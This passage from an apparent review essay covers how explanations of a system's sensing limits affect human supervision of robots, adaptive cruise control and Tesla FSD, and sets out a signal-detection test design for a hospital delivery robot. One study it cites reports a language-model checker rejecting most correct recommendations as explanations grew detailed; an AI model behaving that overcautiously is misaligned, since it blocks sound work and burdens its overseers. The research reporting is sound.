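| The caddy was out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

In the first row, the robot's reactive message was that it could not pick up a screw because it was "not able to" detect one. This was true because the bin was empty, but 52% of viewers wrongly concluded that it held screws the robot couldn't detect. Only 5% thought so after the basic message, which didn't mention detection. The true statement led people to believe that the robot had an observational limit it did not have. Someone who believed this might adjust the lights or the camera instead of adding screws.

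People preferred the proactive message (127 of 186) and rated the robot that gave it higher for trust and intelligence. But this message was both earlier and more informative than the reactive one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of the extra information. Das and colleagues' results suggest that the reason matters even when it comes after the failure. To measure the effect of timing, an experiment would have to give the same reason at both times and let people intervene, whereas LeMasurier and colleagues asked viewers only for a diagnosis and their opinions.

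Assumption checkers can test only what the robot's sensors pick up, so the belt robot could not have one for "this object is green".

### Explanations that people preferred but did not learn more from

*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) explains a failure by finding a different course of action that would have avoided it. The software takes the last few actions before a simulated car crashed and searches for a similar sequence without a crash. It might find that slowing down two steps earlier would have been enough, and it prefers sequences that still work when the other cars behave slightly differently.

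In an online experiment, sixty people split into two groups each saw ten crashes with explanations during training. Both groups learned which action the car should have changed, but only one group also learned what it should have done instead. In the test, everyone saw new crashes without explanations and had to identify the faulty action and suggest a better one.

| | Action and alternative | Action only |
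|---|---|---|
| Identified the faulty action | 42.59% | 42.22% |
| Suggested a successful alternative | 17.03% | 18.5% |

Each person answered nine test questions and the groups were equal in size, so the difference in the first row is one answer out of 270. Yet the group that had seen alternatives rated its explanations as significantly more useful, detailed and actionable, and was significantly more confident that it understood the car's behaviour. The experiment would have looked like a success if the researchers had asked only for opinions.

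In this study, the suggested alternatives added no measurable benefit. Both types of explanation may still have taught people something, but there was no group without explanations to compare them with. The alternatives may not have helped because each one addressed a single crash. A person who learns that this car should have slowed down at this moment still doesn't know what the policy tends to get wrong, so they have little to apply to the next crash. Gajcin and Dusparic themselves suspect that following a chain of several actions was too complex for non-experts.

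The agent in this experiment received the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, so its failures were not due to a missing observation. An explanation based on a constant limit, such as "the car does not detect motorcycles", might carry over to new situations more easily, but the experiment didn't test that.

### Telling a teacher what is unclear

A robot's explanation can also include a request for the information it lacks. In an example from *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu), a person shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table with a laptop on it. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so her distance from the laptop varies from one demonstration to the next. The robot can measure this distance, but it can't tell whether she doesn't care about it or just wasn't paying attention.

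The researchers express this problem in a model of how people demonstrate a task. If τ is a path of the arm, the probability that the person demonstrates it is

P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ)).

Here φᵢ(τ) measures feature i along the path, such as distance from the laptop. The weight θᵢ is how much the person cares about that feature, and βᵢ is how consistently she attends to it while demonstrating. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects the probability. If it is close to zero, she may care little about the feature or may not attend to it consistently, and more demonstrations of the same kind would not show which.

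The method looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. Suppose the cup's tilt stays between one and three degrees in five demonstrations, while its distance from the laptop ranges from 5 to 40 cm. To decide whether such a range is unusually wide, the researchers simulate robots that do and don't try to control each feature, and compare the results. A language model estimates which features people are likely to care about. The robot then produces a message such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and the person responds with new demonstrations, which the software treats as better evidence about the laptop than the old ones.

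In a study with a physical robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after a message that named the unclear features than after no guidance or after watching what the robot did. People could respond to the message immediately. The study measured what people did to help, which is more relevant to supervision than a rating.

However, Merker and colleagues' robot has a different kind of gap from the belt robot's. It already measures the distance to the laptop and only needs to learn how that distance matters, so better demonstrations can solve the problem permanently.

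### Naming the cause and being able to act

The table compares the explanations by whether they named the cause and what people had to do with them.

| Explanation | Named the cause? | What people had to do | Did it help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks at the edges of the robot's view | Showed it in place | Decide who gets an object | Probably |
| Chemical-sensor and camera readings | No | Decide whether to wear gear | No |
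| The same readings plus the microphone's | No | Decide whether to wear gear | Yes |
| Confidence figure | No | Decide whether to wear gear | Yes |
| Generated images with small changes | No | Identify the blind agent and what it couldn't see | Yes |
| Reason after the robot stops | Yes | Identify the cause and choose a repair | Yes, compared with no message |
| Reason before the failure | Yes | Identify the cause | Yes |
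| Alternative driving actions | No | Diagnose and correct new crashes | No more than a simpler explanation |
| Name of the unclear feature | Yes | Give new demonstrations | Yes |

Naming the cause usually helped people who had to find out what was wrong. When an explanation left them to infer the cause, they needed examples that isolated it, as the generated game images did. In the real frames from the same experiment, several things changed at once, which made it easy to infer the wrong cause.

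When people had to decide whether to step in, they could do well without knowing the cause. In the search experiment, people made the best decisions when they saw the confidence figure, even though it didn't identify a sensor. They needed information that differed between the cases where they should intervene and those where they shouldn't. The argument about indistinguishable states applies to operators too. An operator who is told only "safe, no gunmen detected" about two buildings has to treat both the same way, however well she understands the camera.

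This may also be why the house-price prompts, which gave no amounts, did not significantly improve accuracy. The pattern is only suggestive, because these experiments differ in many other ways. The best evidence from a single task comes from the search-robot experiment, but the successful explanations there came from a later round.

### Learned robot policies and language-model agents

None of these seven studies gave people a complete explanation of how a failure resulted from what the system could not observe. The studies also did not test explanations of language-model agents, or of policies that turn camera images and written instructions into a robot's movements. Results for those systems could be worse, because it is harder to find out why they fail.

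Das and colleagues knew the cause of every failure because they had created it. When a learned policy fails, someone has to infer the cause, and the inference may be wrong, as MIND's notes on robot failures often were. The screw-bin experiment suggests that people readily adopt a cause that a message only hints at, so they may well believe an incorrect one that is stated outright.

A language-model agent could cause the same confusion as the robot at the empty screw bin. Suppose it reports that it could not find a customer's invoice. The invoice may not exist, or it may be in a folder the agent has no permission to open. A user who assumes it doesn't exist might issue a second one and bill the customer twice. If the agent instead reported "No invoice found in the 2026 folder; no access to the archive", the user would have a reason to check the archive first.

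## Evidence from drivers who supervise assisted driving

A driver supervising an assisted-driving system may have only a few seconds to notice that it has missed something and take over, so an explanation has to do more for them than for someone diagnosing a robot that has already stopped. Driving is also a fair test, because the driver watches the same road as the car's sensors and can often see what they miss. Researchers can measure a late response in seconds, distance to the car ahead or collisions, instead of relying on people's opinions of the explanation.

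Most of the experiments concern adaptive cruise control (ACC), which holds a set speed on an open road and a set gap behind a slower car. ACC often measures the gap with radar, and engineers know many of radar's weaknesses. A simulator experiment by the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA, 2018) included a radar that lost track of the vehicle ahead on a curve.

ACC of this kind follows rules written by engineers, so anyone who knows them can predict that it will speed up to the set speed if the radar loses the car ahead. The ACC experiments therefore show how drivers use information about limits that engineers already understand. A learned policy has no such rule to look up. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), now the subject of a safety inquiry, relies more on learning. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Elon Musk's view that cameras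 and "silicon neural nets" are the only general solution to self-driving, but the quote doesn't show which of FSD's decisions come from a network and which from written rules.

Misunderstanding even a simple system can be dangerous. Seppelt and Lee (2006), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, cite a 1995 experiment in which drivers approaching a stationary queue failed to intervene because they believed ACC could handle it. They also cite a 1997 experiment in which researchers made an ACC car accelerate unexpectedly during routine driving, and a collision followed a third of the time.

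### A display that helped with braking limits but not with lost radar

Seppelt and Lee tested whether drivers would do better with a continuous display of what adaptive cruise control (ACC) was doing and how close it was to its limits. In a simulator, 24 people each completed four 20-minute drives, two without ACC and two in which they could switch it on and off. The researchers randomly assigned each person to drive with or without the display. The ACC, modelled on that of a 2004 Mercedes, kept 1.5 seconds behind the car ahead and could brake at up to 0.28 g, a third of the car's braking power.

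On the drives in heavy traffic, the car ahead sometimes braked at 0.75 to 0.91 g, much harder than ACC could. On the drives in rain, the radar lost the car ahead for half a second to just over five seconds, and ACC sped up as if the road were empty. Only the rain failures came from missing information, since the radar did detect the braking car in traffic.

The display was a yellow shape on a small dashboard screen. It sank as the gap shrank, grew taller as a collision came closer, and grew wider the faster the driver was closing in. It was a triangle when the driver was catching up with the car ahead or matching its speed, and a trapezoid when that car was pulling away. If the shape grew past a set of dashed lines, ACC had reached its braking limit. The yellow faded towards grey as rain got heavier. When the radar lost the car, the shape froze until the signal returned, then jumped to its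 new position.

| | Hard braking in traffic | Lost radar signal in rain |
|---|---|---|
| What ACC lacked | Enough braking power | Information about the car ahead |
| What the display showed | A shape growing past the limit lines | A fading, frozen shape |
| Effect on braking | Faster and more frequent | No significant difference |

In traffic, drivers without the display took longer to brake as the failures got worse, while drivers with it reacted about equally fast to all of them. There were no collisions with the display and five without it. Seppelt and Lee report this difference as significant (p = 0.025), but five collisions are very few. If each collision had been equally likely in either group, all five would still fall in the same group 6% of the time. One driver may also have had several of them.

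Rain was itself a cue to intervene. In the rain, drivers switched ACC off with its button 37 times while they were, on average, almost two seconds behind the car ahead. They did this 19 times with the display and 18 times without it, so the display apparently added nothing to what they could see through the windscreen. But drivers didn't always respond to the rain early enough. Another 22 interventions in the rain belonged to a group in which drivers acted, on average, about a second and a half before they would have hit the car ahead.

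Drivers often had ACC switched off in the rain, so they encountered few radar failures, which made any benefit of the display hard to detect. Seppelt and Lee also blame the display's design, because the fading colour hid the shape freezing, which was the real sign that the radar had lost the car.

Even a better-designed display would be limited by what the car can detect. ACC can display how close it is to its braking limit because it measures the gap, the closing speed and its own braking. Once the radar has lost the car ahead, the display can show at most that its information is out of date, and only if some part of the system detects the loss. In the simulator, the display could respond to rain and radar failures because the researchers controlled both, but a real car would have to detect them.

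The continuous display seems to have left people with more attention to spare, which counts against the objection that such displays take attention away from the road. During the drives, people also listened to messages about restaurants and answered questions about them. In the rain, those with the display began answering after 2.9 seconds on average, compared with 4.1 seconds for those without it, and were no less accurate. The result in traffic was similar but just short of significance.

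The experiment exposed drivers to as many as 44 failures in 20 minutes, which must have kept them alert. Seppelt and Lee suggest the display might help more in ordinary driving, where failures are rare and drivers become complacent. But it might help less if drivers stop looking at a shape that almost never indicates a problem.

This experiment compared the display with no display, so it did not directly test Seppelt and Lee's conclusion that informing drivers may work better than warning them. *Keeping the driver in the loop* (Seppelt and Lee, 2019) later made that comparison in simulator experiments with 48 drivers. ACC gave drivers either discrete warnings or continuous information about how near it was to its limits. Drivers with continuous information relied on ACC more appropriately, acted before failures more often and understood the system better. Of the three continuous displays,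 the one that combined pictures and sound worked better than those that used only pictures or only sound.

### What happens to a warning that never comes true

Drivers usually learn about a system's limits from a manual or a salesperson, if at all. *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, Matthias Beggiato's dissertation, describes an experiment that he and Josef Krems published in 2013. They divided 51 people into three matched groups of 17 and gave each group a different description of the same adaptive cruise control (ACC) system. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times over six weeks.

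People worked on a visual task on a screen while driving. When a driver did less of the task, the researchers treated this as a sign that the driver expected trouble and was watching the road.

| Description of ACC | Trust and acceptance | Attention to the road |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Rose steadily | Increased before problems arose |
| Left out problems that occurred | Fell steadily | Increased only after a first encounter |
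| Added problems that never occurred | Started lower, then rose | Already weaker on the second drive for the invented problems |

Drivers who knew about a problem beforehand trusted ACC more and more, even though they experienced the failures. Drivers given the flattering description trusted it slightly more at first but lost that trust once the failures began. This is encouraging for manufacturers that worry that disclosing limits will put buyers off, though higher trust does not in itself make driving safer.

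A warning may not last. Drivers in the third group gradually stopped expecting the invented problems, which was reasonable because they had driven the same road three times without encountering them. It would be more worrying if people also forgot real limits that they had not encountered yet.

Drivers do seem to forget the limits of a system when they don't encounter them. *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, by Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, reports a road study of 15 drivers who were new to adaptive cruise control (ACC). The drivers read the relevant parts of the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times in two months. According to Beggiato's dissertation, their trust and their skill with the system levelled off after the fifth drive, or about 185 km. Limits that they had read about but not experienced tended to fade from their understanding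 of the system.

Ten drives on this route total about 370 km. If a limit causes trouble once every 10,000 km on average, a driver has about a 96% chance of finishing all ten drives without encountering it. An uneventful two months would therefore be almost no evidence against the manual, but she would also have had ten drives in which ignoring its warning did no harm. She learns least from experience about the rarest failures, so she most needs reminders of those.

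Beggiato recommends periodic reminders on the car's screen, but neither of his experiments tested them. A reminder might work best near the situation it describes. For example, a car could use a weather forecast to remind the driver about fog before she sets off. If the car repeated every known limit at every start, she would probably learn to dismiss the message.

Drivers could also learn about some limits during ordinary driving. *Deceleration Meter for Enhancing Driver Situation Awareness and Understanding of Functional Limit* (Itoh, 2008) proposed a meter that shows the strongest deceleration of the last several seconds. After ACC has slowed the car sharply, the driver can see from the meter how close ACC came to its braking limit, without experiencing a failure.

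### Knowing a limit and braking in time

Beggiato's experiment measured how much attention drivers gave to a second task, not how quickly they took over. A driver who looks up because she expects trouble has an advantage, but she still has to recognise the failure, decide to act and move her foot, so she can brake too late even if she knows enough about ACC to pass a written test.

Some evidence suggests that drivers' understanding of a system affects how they respond when it fails. Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, studied how 26 people, some of whom already used ACC, dealt with a critical situation in which it failed. Among the users, understanding of the system influenced their reaction, while trust in it had no effect. This supports teaching people how the system works instead of just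 trying to lower their trust. But the researchers studied existing differences in understanding, and people who understand ACC well may also be more careful drivers, so we can't tell from this result how much an explanation would improve someone else's braking.

The time available can also be too short for any explanation to help. A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle in fog needs about 56 metres to stop if it slows by 8 metres per second every second. An alert 50 metres away comes too late for braking alone to prevent the crash, however quickly the driver reacts. If she takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car travels another 45 metres before it starts braking, so the alert has to come at least 101 metres before the obstacle.

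If she knew beforehand that the car might miss vehicles in fog, she could switch the system off and slow down as soon as the fog appeared. She would not need to react quickly, because there would be no emergency yet. The drivers who switched off ACC early when it rained in Seppelt and Lee's study did much the same. An explanation for drivers should therefore use a cue they can recognise early, such as fog.

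The car can also speed up more gently, which gives the driver more time to notice a mistake. In the FHWA experiment, the researchers modelled a system that would change speed less abruptly when the radar lost the vehicle ahead on a curve.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's FSD is meant to recognise when its cameras are no longer working well and warn the driver. In October 2024, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD after reports of four crashes in reduced visibility. It set out to assess whether FSD could detect such conditions and respond appropriately, whether similar crashes had occurred, and what Tesla had changed.

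NHTSA ended that stage on 18 March 2026 with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which lists nine crashes, with one death and one injury. The same day, it opened an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. Jalopnik says this is often the last step before a recall, but NHTSA can also close an inquiry at this stage without one.

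FSD uses only cameras to detect the road and the traffic ahead. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, and developed software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated. According to the March summary, Tesla started work on an update to this software on 28 June 2024, the day after it notified the regulator of a fatal crash that had happened in November 2023.

In the crashes that NHTSA has reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash, or both. In each of the additional crashes that the agency found in Tesla's responses, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead in its path or never detected it. As with the alert at 50 metres, a warning just before impact may come too late for the driver to do anything useful.

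Glare and fog can hide a vehicle from the camera but leave other signs in the image, such as a bright patch or low contrast. Software might therefore learn to detect poor visibility, unlike the colour missing from the belt robot's images. The warning depends on how well the software detects these signs, and because the software also relies on the cameras, it may miss the conditions that make them unreliable.

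In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for more information. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency still calls the failure to detect degraded vision and warn the driver appropriately an "Alleged Defect." The table separates what the agency has concluded so far from what it suspects and what Tesla claims.

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| FSD detected poor visibility too late or not at all in the reviewed crashes | NHTSA's initial finding about those crashes |
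| Drivers may not have known that FSD's view had deteriorated, or that they had to intervene | NHTSA's inference from the reported circumstances |
| The updated detection software might have affected three of the nine crashes | Tesla's own analysis |
| A method called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the effect of glare | Tesla's claim, for which NHTSA has requested test results |
| FSD has a safety defect | An allegation still under investigation |

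The update could have affected the three crashes without preventing them. Even if it would have changed the outcome of all three, Tesla's analysis gives no reason to think it would have helped in the other six. As of March, NHTSA also didn't know when Tesla had introduced photon-counting or which cars had it.

Nine crashes are not enough to estimate how often FSD fails in poor visibility. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, so there may have been more. Calculating a crash rate also requires the distance driven. The July letter requests monthly mileage for each driving mode, which would help. To compare FSD's risk in fog with a human driver's, the agency would also need to know how many of those miles each drove in fog.

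The letter asks Tesla how long FSD takes to detect a problem after it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it switches itself off. It also asks whether alerts were visual, audible or not directed at the driver. According to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the US site Electrek, the agency is also examining a 2024 change that turned the degradation alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. If this account is right, the change would have made drivers less likely to notice the alert when looking away from the screen.

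NHTSA appears to have announced neither a recall nor an end to the inquiry by early October 2026. In its July letter, it asked Tesla which conditions of reduced visibility FSD cannot recognise at all. If Tesla can answer that, it could tell drivers to switch FSD off in those conditions rather than wait for an alert.

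## Testing an explanation with its operators

Studies of other systems can suggest what a good explanation looks like, but the people who will use a particular explanation may still misread or ignore it. An evaluator can find out with a fairly small experiment. The belt robot would make the test too easy, because anyone can spot a red object. So suppose that a hospital robot delivers medicine along a corridor with a glass door. It detects obstacles with a laser scanner, whose light passes straight through the glass. The robot gets the same readings whether the door is open or closed, so it always drives on, and it crashes if the door is closed. An operator watches through a ceiling camera and can press a stop button. Her instructions read:

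> The robot's scanner cannot detect glass, so the robot treats the glass door as open. If you see reflections in the doorway, the door is probably closed. Stop the robot before it gets there.

Reflections are an imperfect cue, so even an operator who understands the instructions will make mistakes.

### Choosing the episodes

The evaluator needs to know how each run would have ended without help. If an operator stops a live robot, nobody learns whether it would have crashed. It is therefore best to let the robot finish every run beforehand, in a simulator or at low speed with a padded bumper, and show operators the recordings.

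Each run with a closed door needs a matching run with the door open and everything else the same, including the lighting and the robot's speed. In a few runs, the closed door should be irrelevant because the robot turns away before reaching it. An operator who has learned only to press stop when a door is closed will stop these runs too.

The evaluator uses some recordings for practice and keeps the rest for the test, preferably from a different corridor so that operators can't rely on remembering a place. The practice set should include both successes and failures. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, showed people clips of three simulated players of the game *Frogger*, one of which had poorly calibrated vision. They compared people's judgements with where each player spent its time and lost its lives. Showing only good or only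 bad moments could give people the wrong expectations.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could recognise an agent's behaviour in new situations. People watched ten videos of a simulated agent, then tried to pick its real behaviour from three videos in which it started in a different room. Those who had seen the agent act in many parts of its environment were right 36% of the time, significantly more often than two groups who had watched other selections (15% and 4%). Guessing would have produced 33%, so the best selection had taught people almost nothing and the other two had misled them. The three groups did not differ significantly on a second task, predicting whether the agent would succeed.

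The hospital test should include both prediction and action. For some recordings, the evaluator pauses the video before the robot reaches the door and asks the operator what will happen next. For others, the video keeps playing and the operator must press the button while the robot can still brake in time. An operator who predicts well but presses too late understands the limit and needs an earlier cue or more practice.

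The participants should be people who will do the job. Of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 20 used lay people or online crowd workers.

### Four groups of operators

The evaluator randomly assigns operators to four groups, which all see the same recordings but read different instructions. Each row of the table adds one thing to the row above it.

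| Group | What operators read | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | How to use the stop button | – |
| Generic warning | The robot sometimes makes mistakes, so watch it carefully | A reason to be alert |
| Irrelevant feature | The scanner cannot detect the colour of the floor | A specific limit |
| True explanation | The instructions about the glass door | The limit that causes the crashes |

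The difference between the first two groups shows how much suspicion alone changes people's behaviour. This effect may be unwelcome, since *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that making overseers aware of their tendency to rely too much on a system could lead them to overcorrect and become biased against its output. Comparing the last two groups isolates the effect of the explanation's content, provided the two texts are similar in length and layout. The statement about floor colour should also be true, so that nobody has to lie to the operators. Comparing the first group with the last gives the total effect of the explanation, which matters most to the hospital.

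An irrelevant explanation can do harm by sending operators to check the wrong thing, and a useful explanation compared with it would then seem better than it is. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports a chess experiment in which something like this may have happened. Participants practised puzzles with no explanation, an empty one such as "This move is the most advantageous", or an informative one that named the tactic. They then solved new puzzles alone. The average test scores were 0.110 with no explanation, 0.102 with empty ones and 0.129 with informative ones. Informative explanations did significantly better than empty ones, but not significantly better than none. If the experiment had included only one of the two control groups, it would have found a significant benefit with the empty explanations as the control, but not with no explanation.

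The chess researchers also discarded 163 of 371 test attempts because people had not finished, had taken over five minutes or had made more than ten mistakes. Such exclusions can hide harm if one type of explanation makes people more likely to give up. In the hospital test, the evaluator should decide on any exclusions beforehand and keep every run in which the operator failed to react.

According to *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), very few studies use empty explanations as a control. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) argues for an uninformative control because receiving any explanation may make people engage more with the task. A checklist in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) recommends including a baseline with no explanation, adding a second baseline such as random explanations in comparative studies, and registering the plan before collecting data.

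If the true explanation makes no difference, it may contain too little information, or people may not be using what it contains. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) separates the best result anyone could achieve with an explanation from the effect of giving it to people. The hospital could estimate the best possible result by letting an expert replay each recording as often as she likes. If she still misses two closed doors in ten, rewording the instructions won't help people catch those two, and the corridor needs a better camera or a strip of tape on the glass.

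### Why ratings cannot replace performance

Asking operators whether they trust the robot or like the explanation is much easier than recording what they do, but their ratings predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), trust ratings correlated at 0.425 with following an AI's recommendations, accounting for about 18% of the variation between people. Even a perfect correlation would show only that people who trust the system more follow it more, including when it is wrong. The chess players' satisfaction did not differ significantly between the three groups, although their test scores did.

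Counting how often people agree with a system has the same weakness. Raees and Papangelis recommend measures that account for whether the system was right. Many of the experiments they reviewed ask people to decide both before and after receiving advice. Researchers can then count how often people correct a wrong decision after correct advice, and how often they keep a right decision despite wrong advice.

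A measure of appropriate reliance that combines cases of correct and wrong advice can rise even if people get no better at rejecting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points. People followed correct advice more often (74.6% of the time, up from 69.9% without explanations), but they were no better at overriding wrong advice (37.7%, compared with 40.0%). For a safety supervisor, overriding wrong advice may matter more.

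### Hits, false alarms and readiness to intervene

Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse how people tell two kinds of situation apart, treats misses and false alarms as separate errors. In the hospital, a hit occurs when the operator stops a run that would have failed, a miss when she doesn't stop a run that fails, and a false alarm when she stops a sound run. The hit rate H is the share of failing runs that she stops, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of sound runs that she stops.

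Suppose an operator supervises 100 runs, all of which go through the glass door. The door is closed in ten of them.

| | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Failing runs stopped (hits) | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Sound runs stopped (false alarms) | 9 of 90 | 27 of 90 |
| Correct decisions | 85% | 71% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.03 | 1.37 |
| Response bias, c | 0.77 | −0.16 |

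The percentage of correct decisions is a poor guide here. It falls with the explanation, and an operator who fell asleep would score 90%.

Sensitivity measures how well she tells failing runs from sound ones, and response bias measures how much evidence she needs before she intervenes. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the usual formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

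The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.8) ≈ 0.84 and z(0.3) ≈ −0.52. With the explanation, d′ is therefore z(0.8) − z(0.3) ≈ 1.37. A d′ of zero means she stops sound and failing runs equally often. A positive c means she is reluctant to intervene, and a negative c means she is ready to.

The explanation made her both readier to intervene and better at telling the runs apart. If only her readiness had changed, a false-alarm rate of 30% would have come with about seven hits instead of eight. Readiness alone could therefore account for three of the four extra hits. A generic warning might have produced those three, so the test needs a group that receives a generic warning.

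Benk and Miller's experiment shows that such shifts can go unnoticed. They asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, with or without help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But people who received the AI's recommendations needed less evidence to decide that a theme was present, and the shift was largest when the recommendations came with explanations. People with more knowledge of the task had higher sensitivity but were just as prone to the shift.

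An explanation can also make an overseer too suspicious. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to check restaurant recommendations, each accompanied by an account of how it had been checked. They varied how detailed the account was and whether labels showed which restaurant each piece of evidence described. The models caught nearly every error whichever account they saw. But as the accounts grew more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that one model rejected rose from 58% to 96%. Labelling the evidence greatly reduced such false alarms but did not eliminate them. People may react differently, but a team that uses a language model to supervise another system should measure how often it raises false alarms as well as how many errors it catches.

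The hospital's figures come from only ten failures per condition. If the explanation had no effect on the hit rate, a gap as large as four versus eight would still arise about one time in six. The evaluator therefore needs many operators, and should calculate uncertainty from the differences between them, since one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. The formula for d′ also breaks down if an operator stops all ten failures, because z(1) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of runs they were counted from. Here it would leave the first d′ at 1.03 and lower the second from 1.37 to 1.27.

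### When the extra stops are worth it

The operator with the explanation stops four more failures and 18 more sound runs. Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad each error is. If we count a needless stop as 1, because a porter has to walk over and restart the robot, and a crash as 20, the explanation cuts the total from 6 × 20 + 9 = 129 to 2 × 20 + 27 = 67. Stopping every run would have totaled 90, which is better than the operator did without the explanation.

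If a crash is only 3 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, perhaps because the robot is light and slow, the explanation raises the total from 6 × 3 + 9 = 27 to 2 × 3 + 27 = 33. The operator's sensitivity has still improved, but she now intervenes too readily. If she kept her new sensitivity and went back to stopping only 10% of sound runs, she would catch about 5.3 failures and the total would be about 23. The explanation may therefore still be worth keeping if it includes a line such as "Stop the robot only if you are fairly sure."

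More generally, let p be the share of runs that would fail, m the cost of a miss and n the cost of a needless stop. The average cost per run is

p(1 − H)m + (1 − p)Fn.

The explanation raises H by 0.4 and F by 0.2, so it lowers the cost only if

m/n > (0.2 / 0.4) × (1 − p)/p.

For the explanation to reduce total harm, a crash has to be more than 4.5 times as bad as a needless stop when one run in ten fails, and more than 49.5 times as bad when one in a hundred fails. In 1,000 runs with ten closed doors, if a crash is counted as 20 needless stops, the same explanation would raise the total from 219 to 337, because there are 990 sound runs that operators might stop needlessly.

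Half of the matched recordings end in a crash, which may make operators readier to press the button than they would be at work. The evaluator can put the measured hit and false-alarm rates into the formula with the real value of p, but this doesn't correct for any change in the operators' behavior. A second test with a realistic mix of recordings would show whether this change occurs.

Operators also need to know the downsides of errors and interventions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which treats human oversight as a signal-detection task, lists people's perceptions of these downsides among the things that shape their judgement. If participants lose nothing by stopping the robot, they will probably stop it too often, so any bonus should reflect the real downsides. Being ready to intervene can still be reasonable. In the model of advice-taking in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), people do best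 by leaning towards the AI's advice when it is more accurate than they are, and away from it when it is less accurate.

### Failures that the explanation did not name

An operator watching the glass door may overlook a jammed wheel. To measure this, the evaluator adds runs that fail for reasons the explanation doesn't mention, and counts hits separately for each cause.

Suppose ten added runs end with a jammed wheel, and the operator stops five of them without the explanation but only three with it. At a cost of 20 per miss, the explanation lowers the total over all 110 runs from 229 to 207. That is a reduction of 22, compared with 62 before the runs were added, although the explanation works as well as before on the door. If jammed wheels were twice as common, it would increase the total cost.

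In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) found a similar danger in experiments where language models stood in for people. The models judged forecasts of a household's electricity use, with and without a well-written explanation. The explanations did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks, and they made the models worse at flagging unreliable forecasts for unusual inputs. A comparison with empty explanations suggested that the mere presence of text had raised the models' confidence. The experiments would be worth repeating with people.

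If the explanation reduces hits on unnamed failures, the evaluator can try adding a sentence about other problems and repeat the test. The generic-warning group is a useful comparison because its members had no special reason to focus on the door.

### After a delay, under pressure and with a new policy

A test straight after the briefing, like the one in the chess experiment, measures what people can do while the explanation is fresh. The glass door might stay open for weeks, and Beggiato's drivers tended to forget limits they had read about but not encountered. Some operators should therefore take the test only after, say, six weeks. They should not also take it on the first day, because that would remind them of the door. Raees and Papangelis note that research has rarely examined how people's reliance develops over time.

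Real operators rarely watch one robot in silence, so the evaluator can repeat the test while participants answer calls or watch three robots at once, and record how well they do the other work. Carefully checking every doorway might prevent crashes but leave calls unanswered. Examining evidence can also slow decisions. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, while those who received only a recommendation took 28.9 seconds, with no significant difference in accuracy.

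Explanations also go out of date when the robot changes. Suppose engineers add an ultrasonic sensor that detects glass and retrain the robot to use it. The evaluator should then test operators on recordings of the new version, with and without updated instructions, to see whether the new instructions reduce needless stops at closed doors.

Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested ways to help people judge such a change. In their experiment, 280 people corrected an agent in a simple game. After each update, most saw the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. One group saw both policies in the situation they had just corrected, and another saw them in a situation chosen to maximize the difference in score. When an update made the agent worse overall, 42.0% of the first group's choices were correct, compared with 72.7% of the second group's.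 The two groups were about equally satisfied with what they saw. For the hospital robot, the most useful pair of clips would show both versions approaching a closed glass door. The evaluator should also include ordinary corridors, in case the retraining made something else worse.

### Comparing the explanation with other remedies

The hospital could also add the ultrasonic sensor, have the robot request help at the door, or stop using the robot in that corridor. The evaluator can test most of these options on the same recordings. The next table keeps the invented results for the operator and assumes that the sensor leads to one missed door and two needless stops. It also assumes that a request for help costs 0.3, because somebody has to look at a camera image, that this person misses one closed door in ten, and that a delivery by a porter costs 1.

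| Remedy, over 100 runs | Crashes | Other costs | Total if a crash costs 3 | If it costs 20 | If it costs 200 |
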